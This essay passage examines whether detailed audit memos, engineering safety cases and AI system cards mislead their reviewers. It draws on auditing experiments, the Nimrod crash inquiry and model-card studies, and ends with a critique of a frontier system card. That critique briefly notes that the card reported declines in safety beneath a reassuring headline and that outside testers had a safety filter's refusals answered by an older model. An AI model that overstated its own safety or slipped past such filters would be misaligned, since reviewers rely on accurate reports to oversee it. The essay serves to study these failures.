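However, unlike readers of a system card, the reviewers received the same background material as the preparers, so they could compare the memo with the evidence behind it.

### Reviewing from a distance

Distance from the preparer can also weaken a review. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2007), in *The effects of audit review format on the quality of workpaper documentation*, compared reviewers who met the preparer in person with reviewers who worked electronically from another location. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally produced weaker documentation. Their reviewers didn't recognise this or compensate for it, so they made worse judgements than the face-to-face reviewers.

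This seems to conflict with the results on slanted memos and component memos, where reviewers did adjust. One possible reason is that experienced readers can find something to object to in a slanted memo or an oddly favorable rating, but see less to make them suspicious when the preparer has only documented the work less thoroughly.

Most people who read a system card do so remotely and never speak to its writers, so this finding is worrying for AI safety. The comparison isn't exact, though. The problem in the experiment began with preparers who took less care because they expected a remote review, and an AI developer that expects thousands of critical readers may take more care.

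### Warnings from inherited tests

Much of the evidence in an audit now comes from software, as it does in AI evaluation. Automation complacency occurs when people check a task less because they trust an automated tool to do it. Peters (2022), in *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism*, found that auditors were less sceptical of work by an automated tool than of the same work by a teammate. Peters argues that they relied on the tool's output instead of looking for information themselves. Putting auditors in a "counterarguing" mindset, which made them more willing to argue against what they read, reduced the effect.

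But people can also neglect a tool's warning without trusting the tool too much. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023; journal publication 2025), 173 auditors in the Netherlands checked a company's sales figures. Reported sales had grown, and the other financial figures were consistent with that growth, but non-financial measures such as the number of employees and customers had fallen sharply. A company that sells more while it shrinks may be inventing sales. One of five charts made the mismatch easy to see.

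The researchers tested whether it mattered who had made the charts. They asked one group to plan what data to use, told its members how many hours they had spent on the work, and had them create one of the charts that didn't contain the warning. They told a second group that a colleague called Sam had made the charts. A third group also got Sam's charts, along with a memo about how Sam had chosen and checked the data and how long it had taken. All three groups then worked with the same five charts and the same data.

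| Group | Wanted more testing | Raised the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Developed the charts | 54% | 37% |
| Inherited the charts | 26% | 21% |
| Inherited the charts with a memo | 34% | 47% |

(An auditor "raised the warning" by planning to test the mismatch, asking the client's management about it or telling their own manager.)

The first two groups had about 35 people each, so 54% and 26% correspond to roughly 19 and 9 auditors. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference between 37% and 21% is only marginally significant.

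Fewer of the auditors who inherited the charts acted on the mismatch, although the groups did not differ significantly in whether they noticed it or in how far they trusted the charts. So this wasn't really automation complacency. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker sense that the test was "theirs", and their statistical analysis gives that explanation some support. Time pressure may have contributed, because everyone knew that the work was about to go over budget and that the client's filing deadline was close.

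A fourth group had no charts and worked from the raw data. In this group, 53% raised the warning, significantly more than the 21% of auditors who had inherited charts. By that measure, having a colleague's finished test was worse than having no test, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how many wanted more testing. The auditors without charts spent about 13 minutes on the data, compared with 9 for those who had developed the charts.

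The memo is the most interesting part of the experiment for AI safety because it documented a test. It more than doubled the share of auditors who raised the warning. The share who wanted more testing rose only from 26% to 34%, which was not statistically significant, although NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* presents it as a substantial improvement. Apparently the memo encouraged auditors to pass the problem on more than to work on it.

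It is unclear why the memo helped. It did not make auditors trust the charts more, and it did not clearly make the charts feel more like their own, except among auditors with high empathy scores. In the half of the sample with higher empathy scores, 55% of auditors with the memo raised the warning, against 11% of those without it. In the other half, the figures were 38% and 33%. Perhaps the more empathetic auditors sympathized with Sam, who had put in many hours, but the groups in this comparison were small.

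This result counts against the idea that detailed documentation generally makes reviewers complacent. But Sam's memo accompanied a test that had flagged a possible problem, and the experiment did not include a memo about a test that found no problem. Many of the tests in a system card have favorable results, and a reader who takes them more seriously after reading a long account of the method may become surer that the model is safe.

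Auditors have also begun to use generative AI for parts of their work, which makes them reviewers of its output. Holmstrom and Peters, in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, predict that this will make auditors less motivated and worsen their later judgement, even on tasks they do by hand. They propose to have some auditors complete a task on loan losses themselves and others prompt an AI to do it, then compare the two groups on a later task. The study has no results yet. The 2022 experiment by Peters gives some reason to doubt the prediction, because it found no drop in vigilance on later tasks.

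### When auditors discount AI

Other experiments found the opposite of complacency. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 auditors examined a bank's estimate of how much it would lose on its loans and decided how large a correction to propose. Their own firm had produced evidence that the estimate was too low. Some auditors learned that this evidence came from the firm's human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. Both groups received the same description of its accuracy and reliability.

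The auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI rather than a human specialist, but only if the bank had reached its own estimate by a highly structured process, systematically updating the value of its collateral from detailed market data. In the version where the bank relied on its loan officers' judgement, the auditors treated evidence from the two sources alike.

So an orderly procedure made auditors more willing to side with the client against the AI. Auditors also rated the bank's evidence more highly when the process was structured, whether an AI or another source had contradicted it, so the finding is relevant to safety documents even when no AI disputes them. But the bank had selected the market data, just as an AI developer largely selects the tests in its risk report, and a systematic method can't make up for a poor choice of inputs.

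Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that auditors relied more on an AI system's evidence when it was explained in more detail, but less on a human specialist's. They gave 98 audit managers evidence that an insurer had set aside $28 million too little for claims. The evidence came from either a human specialist or an AI system, with either a brief outline of the method or a thorough account.

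The managers relied more on the human than on the AI when they had the brief outline. The thorough account led them to rely more on the AI and less on the human, so they gave the two about the same weight. Commerford and Holman think that managers with little detail used a rule of thumb about whom to trust, while those with more detail could consider the evidence itself.

This is probably the best evidence from auditing in favour of detailed documents. The evidence was the same whoever supplied it, so it made more sense to treat the two sources alike. The experiment can't show whether the final level of reliance was right, because an estimate of future claims has no known answer. But it shows that detail can lower a reader's confidence as well as raise it, apparently depending on what the reader assumed beforehand. After reading the same long system card, a reader who distrusts AI companies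 and one who admires them might change their confidence in opposite directions.

Auditors may also discount AI because it makes them feel inadequate. In *Coping with changing skill requirements* (2025), Mark Peecher and three colleagues ran two experiments in which a specialist gave auditors advice that relied either more or less on AI. The specialist always reached the same conclusion, according to the researchers' article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026). Before starting the case, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill and others about their strongest. Only those who had written about their weakest skill discounted the advice that relied heavily on AI and thought less of the specialist's competence.

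The second experiment in Moone's *Study* (2026) added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. Spending a few minutes writing about a strength, a subject unrelated to the evidence, led auditors to give the same AI-based advice more weight than this group did. A reviewer who feels out of their depth with a technical safety document might therefore dismiss it when they should ask for help.

A tool's reputation can have the opposite effect. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which 84 auditors assessed the value of a client's business unit. The researchers had planted errors that overstated its value. They told the auditors that the partner in charge thought earlier audits had been either too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and that their analytics tool was either more or less sophisticated than others on the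 market.

When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors gave too much weight to evidence that suited the partner if their tool was described as sophisticated, but not if the same tool was described as less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference. The researchers suggest that a sophisticated tool made auditors more confident that their supervisor would approve of a conclusion the client liked.

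The experiments suggest that convenience matters as much as trust in machines. Accepting a tool's work saves effort, and discounting an AI that contradicts the client avoids an argument. A sophisticated tool may have made auditors more comfortable going along with what the partner wanted. This is an inference from separate studies, and it doesn't explain everything, because the auditors who had written about their weaknesses seem to have been protecting their self-esteem.

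If this is roughly right, a reviewer's mistakes will favor whichever conclusion is convenient. Inside an AI company shortly before a launch, the convenient conclusion is usually that the model is safe enough. For an outside critic with a reputation for finding problems, it may be that the document is inadequate.

### What carries over to AI safety

The results apply best to staff at AI companies who review their colleagues' work. These reviewers can usually question the writers and face deadlines and a boss with preferences, as auditors do. The findings on who built a test are also relevant to outside evaluators who reuse other people's benchmarks.

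Auditors work from common standards. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards*, the rules of the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, include separate standards on sampling, fraud and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). The $28 million in the insurance experiment was above the materiality threshold, so the managers knew that it mattered. AI developers have no such common threshold when they describe risks as "low" or "very low".

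Another US standard requires auditors to document relevant information that is inconsistent with their conclusions, as Agoglia, Beaudoin and Tsakumis explain. AI developers can largely choose whether to do this. The auditing profession also has rules for a second review. ISCA's *SSQM 2* (2021), a Singaporean standard, describes an objective evaluation of the audit team's significant judgements and conclusions. The participants in the experiments worked under such rules every day and still made mistakes. But the rules do make audit files more uniform than AI safety documents, so a reviewer is more likely to notice that something is missing.

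Auditors can also get into legal trouble. SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* calls them gatekeepers and points to their duties under US law on detecting illegal acts. In *The Impact of Requiring Audit Documentation on Judgments of Audit Quality*, legal professionals judged auditors who had or hadn't investigated inconsistent evidence. When the rules required documentation, the legal professionals gave auditors credit for investigating only if they had documented it. An auditor therefore has a selfish reason to record bad news. Someone who reviews a system card in their spare time has no such duty and is unlikely to be sued for missing something.

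Access to the underlying records probably matters more than either of these. The experienced reviewers who corrected the component memos had all 126 items of evidence. The audit reviewers corrected two-thirds of an error on average, and an outsider with only a system card would probably correct less.

Auditors get more feedback than AI safety reviewers do, because inspectors check their work and publish what they find. But complex estimates, such as future loan losses, often have no objectively correct answer, and auditors seldom learn promptly whether they judged one well. The experiments on estimates may therefore be a better guide to AI safety than those on fraud, where researchers already knew what had gone wrong at the company.

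Some feedback might make reviewers of AI models worse at their job. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that auditors were less sceptical about the items a tool had flagged when the tool produced more false alarms. Catastrophes are rare, so almost every warning about an AI model will look like a false alarm a year later, even the justified ones.

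## Do safety cases mislead the people who review them?

Some safety cases have misled the people who had to approve them, at least once with fatal results. Nobody knows how often this happens, or whether another kind of document would mislead reviewers less. Researchers have run many experiments on auditors but hardly any on the engineers and officials who review safety cases. The evidence is mostly one accident inquiry, one small study of faulty arguments and a long dispute among engineers.

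### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

After a two-year investigation, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the manufacturers had introduced the danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

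The Nimrod's safety case should have identified the hazard. Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for British military aircraft, and three organisations worked on this one. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

The resulting documentation was long but had large gaps. According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot pipe, number H73, was both, so the two groups overlap and the percentages can't be added. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended further work.

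The document still passed review. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, which, according to the executive summary, should have been a "wake up call".

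Most of the people who approved the Nimrod safety case hadn't read it properly, and anyone who had would presumably have noticed all the open hazards, so it isn't really an example of detail persuading a careful reader. They were reassured because the document existed and a competent company seemed to have done the work. A 317-page system card could reassure people in the same way, including those who never open it.

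They also started out too confident. Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record without a disaster is evidence of safety, but this one was weaker evidence than it looked. The fuel most likely overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and the aircraft had only had permanent refuelling equipment since about 1989. The air force had also been flying the aircraft harder since the late 1990s.

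### Thud factor

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told a nuclear industry conference that the Nimrod safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The ministry signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in it, and very few knew it existed.

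He also listed a dozen faults he had found in military safety cases generally, several of them about length. Authors padded their reports to justify an invoice or add "thud factor", and they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors paid more attention to whether the authors had followed the right process than to the substance.

Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

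Diagrams can add to the problem. Many engineers use Goal Structuring Notation to show a safety case's argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Haddon-Cave had seen trees that were yards long, and he warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He also cites Tim Kelly, a York engineer who did much to establish these methods. Kelly thought that complex, colourful diagrams dazzle people and make both authors and viewers overconfident, although the number of boxes doesn't show how good the argument is.

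This closely resembles the worry about AI documents, and Kelly had every reason to like the diagrams. But neither he nor Haddon-Cave measured anyone's confidence. Haddon-Cave also began with an aircraft that had crashed, and nobody would have held a two-year inquiry into an equally bloated safety case for an aircraft that never caught fire. The Nimrod is therefore an example of how a review can fail, and we can't estimate from it how often reviews fail.

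Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and concluded that a competent one would have saved XV230. He recommended making them shorter, involving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases" to remind people that they are meant to manage risk rather than assume safety. Renaming them may not achieve much by itself. Anthropic calls its document a Risk Report, but the August edition still consists largely of claims that various risks are low.

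### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem lies in the aim of a safety case, not just in bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to show that a system is safe, she argues, will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook signs that it isn't.

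An engineer arguing that some brakes are safe may collect results that safe brakes would produce without asking how often unsafe brakes would produce them too. Without that half of the likelihood ratio, a reviewer can read a hundred such results and still not know how much to change their confidence that the brakes are safe.

Leveson thinks the reviewer of a safety case can pick up the author's bias. Engineers argued about this on the System Safety mailing list in February 2014, in the thread *NYTimes* (2014). Andrew Rae summarised her view there as saying that a safety case leads the regulator to think like the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary.

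Leveson's preferred alternative to safety cases is to tell developers what they must do. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, argued that developers who have to follow a specific process aren't open to confirmation bias, because they don't select what to show the regulator and can't ignore negative evidence. This seems too strong. A developer can follow a required test exactly and still interpret a borderline result generously, and whoever wrote the requirements may have left out the test that mattered. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, warned of a false comfort in compliance as well as in complexity, since people who comply with long regulations can end up concentrating on the process instead of the problem.

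But she is right that it matters who selects the evidence. AI developers mostly select their own, so her objection also applies to system cards and risk reports, whether or not they look like formal arguments.

Squair (2014), another engineer in the thread, wrote in *NYTimes* that he would have more faith in a case that argued why the system was "unsafe". He also wrote that people should treat a safety claim like a scientific hypothesis and challenge it with independent evidence before accepting it. AI researchers have since proposed something similar, which they call a counter-case.

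Leveson and Haddon-Cave draw different lessons from the Nimrod crash. In the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, Leveson describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. She gives the Nimrod as her example and says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. Haddon-Cave's report blamed the Nimrod's own safety case and the culture of "paper safety" around it. Almost nobody read that safety case, so it can't have drawn many readers into its author's way of thinking. The crash is therefore better evidence for Leveson's complaint about paperwork than for her theory of confirmation bias.

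### Two reviewers and three safety cases

To test that theory, we need to know what happens when someone reads a safety case properly. The closest evidence comes from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). They had analysed several accidents and suspected that faulty reasoning was common in safety arguments. They found eight publicly available safety cases and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

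Two of the researchers separately read all three, highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty, and noted why. They then compared their comments and agreed on which ones described real fallacies.

| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Running European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
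| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

(The reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections to the waste store was mistaken, so the total is 2.)

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that didn't support the claim above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of the four reasons given for it concerned validity. The other three were that someone had specified various parts of the training, which could also be true of a bad course. In the second case, both reviewers noticed that the argument covered each region of airspace separately and left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

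The reviewers' lists for the first case had only four fallacies in common, which suggests there were more to find. A method from ecology gives a rough estimate of how many. To count the fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of the next catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

Here, reviewer A found 4 of the 18 fallacies that B found, or 22%. If A also found 22% of all the fallacies in the document, then A's 15 imply a total of about

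$$\frac{15 \times 18}{4} = 67.5$$

By this estimate, two trained people reading nine pages missed more than half of what was wrong with them.

However, the estimate assumes that both reviewers marked everything they noticed, and A didn't. One faulty inference appeared 15 times in the argument. B marked it every time, while A marked it four times and then ignored the rest. If A had marked all 15, A's count would have been 26, the overlap 15, and the estimate about 31, only two more than the reviewers found.

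If we instead count the repeated inference once, A found 12 different fallacies and B found 4, with one in common. That gives an estimated total of 48, of which they found 15. But an overlap of one is too small for a reliable estimate. The method also assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to spot, which is surely false. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers tend to find the obvious ones, and too high if they are good at spotting different kinds.

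I wouldn't rely on the 68, then, but the reviewers did disagree. Apart from the repeated inference, A found 11 fallacies in the first case and B found 3, and none were the same. Each reviewer also reported two places where the language was ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that A found a greater variety because A had more experience of logic and argument.

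A reviewer who assumed their own list was complete would have been overconfident about the document. The study doesn't show whether either reviewer did, because nobody asked how confident they were. It also doesn't show that the airspace was dangerous, because the researchers examined the form of the arguments, and a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

Both reviewers found the waste store's argument, the longest of the three at 22 pages, the most compelling, and it had by far the fewest fallacies. This is weak evidence against the idea that longer documents hide more problems. But the waste store's argument was in prose and the other two were in diagrams, and gaps may be easier to see in a diagram.

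### The fallacy of the verbose argument

After this exercise, Greenwell and colleagues compared five general lists of fallacies and compiled a list of 33 for people who write and review safety cases. One is the "verbose argument", which they class as a diversionary argument. They define diversionary arguments as those with excessive irrelevant material that could distract a reader from a weakly supported claim. They advise reviewers of a wordy argument to check whether some of its premises serve only to distract.

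This shows that safety engineers recognised the problem 20 years ago, but not how common it is. The reviewers did not count verbose arguments in the three safety cases, but they reported five "red herrings", a related fault.

The category of irrelevant padding may also be too narrow. In the experiment on fraud memos, the auditors who recorded the most evidence were the worst at judging the company's weaknesses, but much of their extra material was relevant. A reviewer who looked only for padding would have found little to object to.

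Another fallacy on the list, "arguing from ignorance", is a reason to want more detail. It means supporting a claim by saying that there is no evidence against it. This isn't a fallacy if the author describes a thorough search that found nothing. So when an AI developer reports no sign of dangerous behaviour, a long account of where its testers looked is part of the evidence, because a reviewer can't otherwise tell whether the search was thorough.

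Greenwell and colleagues left fallacies off their list if they thought them unlikely in a safety case. They assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, and they omitted wishful thinking because they thought nobody would state it openly. Three years later, Haddon-Cave reported that BAE Systems had deliberately kept quiet about the open hazards, and that almost everyone had assumed the Nimrod was safe. A reviewer who checked the written argument against the list wouldn't have caught the concealment or the assumption of safety.

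The researchers planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for planted fallacies, some with the list and some without. That would have been a much better test than their own reading, because the researchers would have known how many fallacies there were.

### Does a clearer structure help?

Setting out an argument more clearly seems a sensible way to help reviewers find faults they would otherwise miss. Most methods for doing this go back to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided arguments into parts in the 1950s. Data support a claim, and a warrant is the reason they support it. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier indicates how strongly the claim holds, and rebuttals are the circumstances in which the claim would fail.

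Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, tested whether Toulmin's method of structuring arguments helps people evaluate or communicate them. Some software for information analysts uses the method, but no controlled research had shown that it helps. Participants evaluated and explained the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. Using Toulmin's structure helped with one article but not with the other. Participants also found the structures hard to produce, and came up with very different ones from the same text.

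So if two reviewers each draw a diagram of the argument in the same system card, they may assess two different arguments. Reviewers of safety cases usually get a diagram that the author has already drawn, and the experiment doesn't show how well people judge those. These documents are also usually much longer than 2,000 words.

Hobbs (2015) addressed Leveson's problem directly in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*. He writes that other researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. In an experiment, he tested whether the notation used for an argument influences its structure. This matters because a notation with no place for objections might discourage authors from including any. But a better structure doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge the system more accurately.

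People who use safety cases seem to like their structure, with reservations. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine practitioners and researchers, including two assessors from a US certifying agency. Seven said a clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor valued being able to tell a manufacturer exactly where the problem was.

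Participants said their biggest difficulty was finding their way around large safety cases and understanding them, especially when they were presented as diagrams. Some also worried that manufacturers had too much freedom to leave things out. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and safety conferences, and nine of the 45 people they invited agreed to take part, so the participants were probably keener on safety cases than most engineers.

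One of the analysts said that writing the argument down made him notice assumptions and ask whether he had evidence for them. This helps the author but not the reviewer. It also helps explain Haddon-Cave's complaint about consultants who write the whole safety case in a back office, because the people who run the system then lose the benefit too.

### Would another kind of document do better?

Supporters of safety cases accept some of this criticism. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins work at the University of York, where much of the theory originated. In *Safety Cases*, they reject criticisms based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers always wait until the end of development to write a safety case, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

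The criticism they reject is closer to the truth in AI, where, as Feakins and colleagues complained, most safety cases begin after the model exists. This makes confirmation bias more likely, because a developer that has already paid to train a model and set a launch date is under a lot of pressure to find it safe.

Habli and colleagues also found very little serious research on whether safety cases are worth the effort. The main study relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes". They point out that researchers haven't shown most other safety methods to be effective either, because accidents are rare and companies won't build the same system twice to compare two methods. They think it is fairer to ask whether safety cases work better than the alternatives.

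They sketch a study that would compare a structured safety case for aircraft software with a table of hazards and with the documents that an aviation standard already requires. Researchers would assess how well engineers understood the hazards and count safety incidents over five years. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference for wheel brakes but would reduce incidents with software that taxis an aircraft by itself, because that software is much newer. If so, structured arguments should be especially useful for frontier models. But too much formal rigour could also hide the uncertainties that are hardest to formalise, and frontier models have many of these.

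The strongest reply to Leveson came from Peter Ladkin, who taught logic for decades and works closely with safety assessors. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) says that an assessor deals with a set of documents containing arguments and evidence, and probably a couple of the people who wrote them. This is so whether or not the rules call the documents a safety case, and in civil aviation they don't. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of rules. If the documents are the same, he argues, any psychological bias should be the same too.

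This is a good argument against blaming the label, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson, because the documents will differ if the developer can choose the evidence under one set of rules but not the other. Ladkin's other support is mostly personal experience. He says he has seen no systematic bias among trained students or the assessors he works with, but a biased assessor wouldn't necessarily look biased to a colleague.

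The experiments on auditors fall somewhere between the two. The format of the fraud memos affected the people who wrote them, which we would not expect from Ladkin's argument. But reviewers who had the underlying evidence corrected most of the difference.

Ladkin also thinks that Leveson is misusing the term "confirmation bias". In his earlier message, he says that it originally had a narrower meaning, in which someone believes something, acts and experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more for that reason alone. He doubts that this describes someone assessing a safety case. It does seem to describe the people who flew the Nimrod for 30 years and concluded that it was safe, though their confidence came from the flying rather than from the safety case.

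He concedes that if people accept a safety case because there is a lot of it and honest, dedicated people worked hard on it, that is "a bias worthy of a name", though he wouldn't call it confirmation bias. This is the point that matters most for AI documents. Another post in the thread, in *NYTimes*, lists the claims in dispute and identifies the effect on reviewers as the one scientific disagreement. Nobody in the exchange had an experiment that could settle it.

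### Building the doubts in

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) tries to fix the problem without waiting for experimental evidence. He accepts that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, often come too late, and can become a paperwork exercise. He wants people writing safety cases to challenge their own argument as they write it, and he doesn't think new notations or software will help much.

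The method has six stages. The author develops one level of the argument, looks for challenges to it, decides how to deal with each one, and makes the changes before going on to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the result, and someone keeps checking it while the system is in use.

Hawkins demonstrates this on an insulin pump. The first version of the argument says that the pump is adequately safe because its makers have dealt with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The author then looks for reasons to doubt this. One is that the materials in earlier pumps caused allergic reactions, which aren't on the list, so the author adds them as a fourth hazard that the makers must show they have dealt with. Another is that the list may still be incomplete, so the author has to justify how the makers drew it up, and users need a way to report new hazards.

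He also separates two kinds of argument. One explains how the makers have reduced each risk, and the other explains why anyone should trust the evidence, for instance because qualified people carried out the analysis. When authors mix them, he says, the result is often large and rambling, and readers lose track of the main argument. AI developers could adopt this separation fairly easily, and it would shorten what a reviewer has to read first without removing anything.

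I am less sure about Hawkins's treatment of the challenges. He wants to record every challenge and the author's answer, but hide this record from the main diagram unless the reader asks for it. He thinks the record will give readers confidence that the author has dealt with all the issues and counteracted confirmation bias. It could also give them too much confidence, because the author chose the challenges and readers can't easily tell from a long list of resolved ones whether the most serious one is missing.

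The independent review is supposed to catch what the author missed. Hawkins expects it to find fewer major problems if authors follow his method, because they will have fixed those problems earlier. But reviewers who expect to find little may not look very hard, and a short list of findings could then mean either a good safety case or a poor review. He plans to try the method on more complex systems and to have other authors assess it. Neither step would show whether reviewers become better at telling a safe system from an unsafe one.

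## Do model cards and system cards support the claims they make?

Model cards and system cards often don't support their claims, or don't support them well enough for an outsider to check. In one broad count, fewer than two in five claims in AI documentation were well supported, and safety claims were less well supported than the rest. The long system cards from frontier developers contain much more evidence, but their summaries are sometimes more reassuring than the results later in the document.

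### How many claims come with evidence

*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports ratings for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The ratings used a three-point scale based on OECD policy.

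| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

The scale measures whether a reader could verify a claim, not whether the claim is true. A developer will get a poor rating for describing an excellent test in one sentence, and might get a good one for describing a bad test thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which presents a system for combining published evaluation results, warns that developers may treat a high completeness score as a sign that the evaluation itself was rigorous.

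Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, tries to keep detailed documentation from inflating reviewers' confidence by using two separate measures. The auditor rates how well a document supports a claim, from 0 to 4 in each of eight categories, and combines the ratings into a weighted total out of 100. The auditor also labels confidence in the evidence as high, medium or low. A claim gets "high" only if the methods are public and outsiders have seriously challenged or repeated the work. A well-organised card whose evidence is mostly redacted could score 90 and still get "low".

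Mahule's figures are also less precise than they look. The reported margin of error for the share of well-supported claims is 33.5% to 42.8%, almost exactly what you get by treating all 412 claims as independent. But the claims come from only 92 documents, and an author who leaves out the evidence for one claim will probably do so for others, so the real margin is likely wider. The reported margin also doesn't cover disagreement between raters, which can be large, as it was between the two researchers who looked for fallacies in safety cases.

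The result for safety claims is even less certain, because the percentages could come from a sample as small as 57 claims. With a sample that small, the well-supported share could be anywhere from about 15% to 38%.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly all had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But developers often filled these fields with general disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the model was tested or how it failed. The most popular models were no better documented than the others. These figures are probably generous, because Chae and colleagues measured documentation partly by counting safety-related keywords, and a disclaimer can contain as many of those as a real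 test report.

A vague disclaimer is unlikely to make anyone overconfident. Frontier system cards carry more risk, because strong evidence on one subject may make reviewers more confident about others. Khuu and colleagues identified 74 claims in the GPT-5 system card and inferred 22 safety requirements that the claims seemed to address. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned a single requirement, on chemical and biological capabilities. Only one concerned fairness, and it gave the model's scores on one bias benchmark without defining fairness. On emotional dependence, OpenAI described planned research but gave no evidence that the model was safe.

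It makes sense to spend more pages on weapons than on bias. Khuu and colleagues also wrote the requirements themselves, so OpenAI never explicitly promised that "GPT-5 shall be fair". But a reader of a thorough chapter on biology may assume the developer was equally thorough about everything else.

### Simula's criticisms of the Fable 5 card

Most of Simula's criticisms of the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card are accurate when checked against the card, but Simula's public summary omits some important context.

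Simula first complains that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because the results depend on Anthropic's own testing methods, large computing budgets or settings that aren't publicly available. This is correct. Anthropic writes that it ran most of the evaluations itself, and it gives Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Fable 5 is public, but outside testers had trouble testing it too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when a safety filter blocked a question, testers using the programming interface got a refusal. They could either count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it.

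Some of the tests that outsiders can't repeat are among the better ones. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished genetic sequences for two tests, so the model couldn't have seen the answers in training. The UK AI Security Institute made its tests more realistic using technical data that Anthropic doesn't offer to the public. Publishing these tests would make them easier to check but also easier for a model to memorise.

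Simula's most serious charge is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The three declines it mentions are quite different from one another.

First, the model handles conversations about self-harm less well than earlier models did. Anthropic reports this in the executive summary and says it largely dealt with the problem by changing the instructions that its claude.ai app gives the model. That change presumably doesn't help people who use the model through other companies' products.

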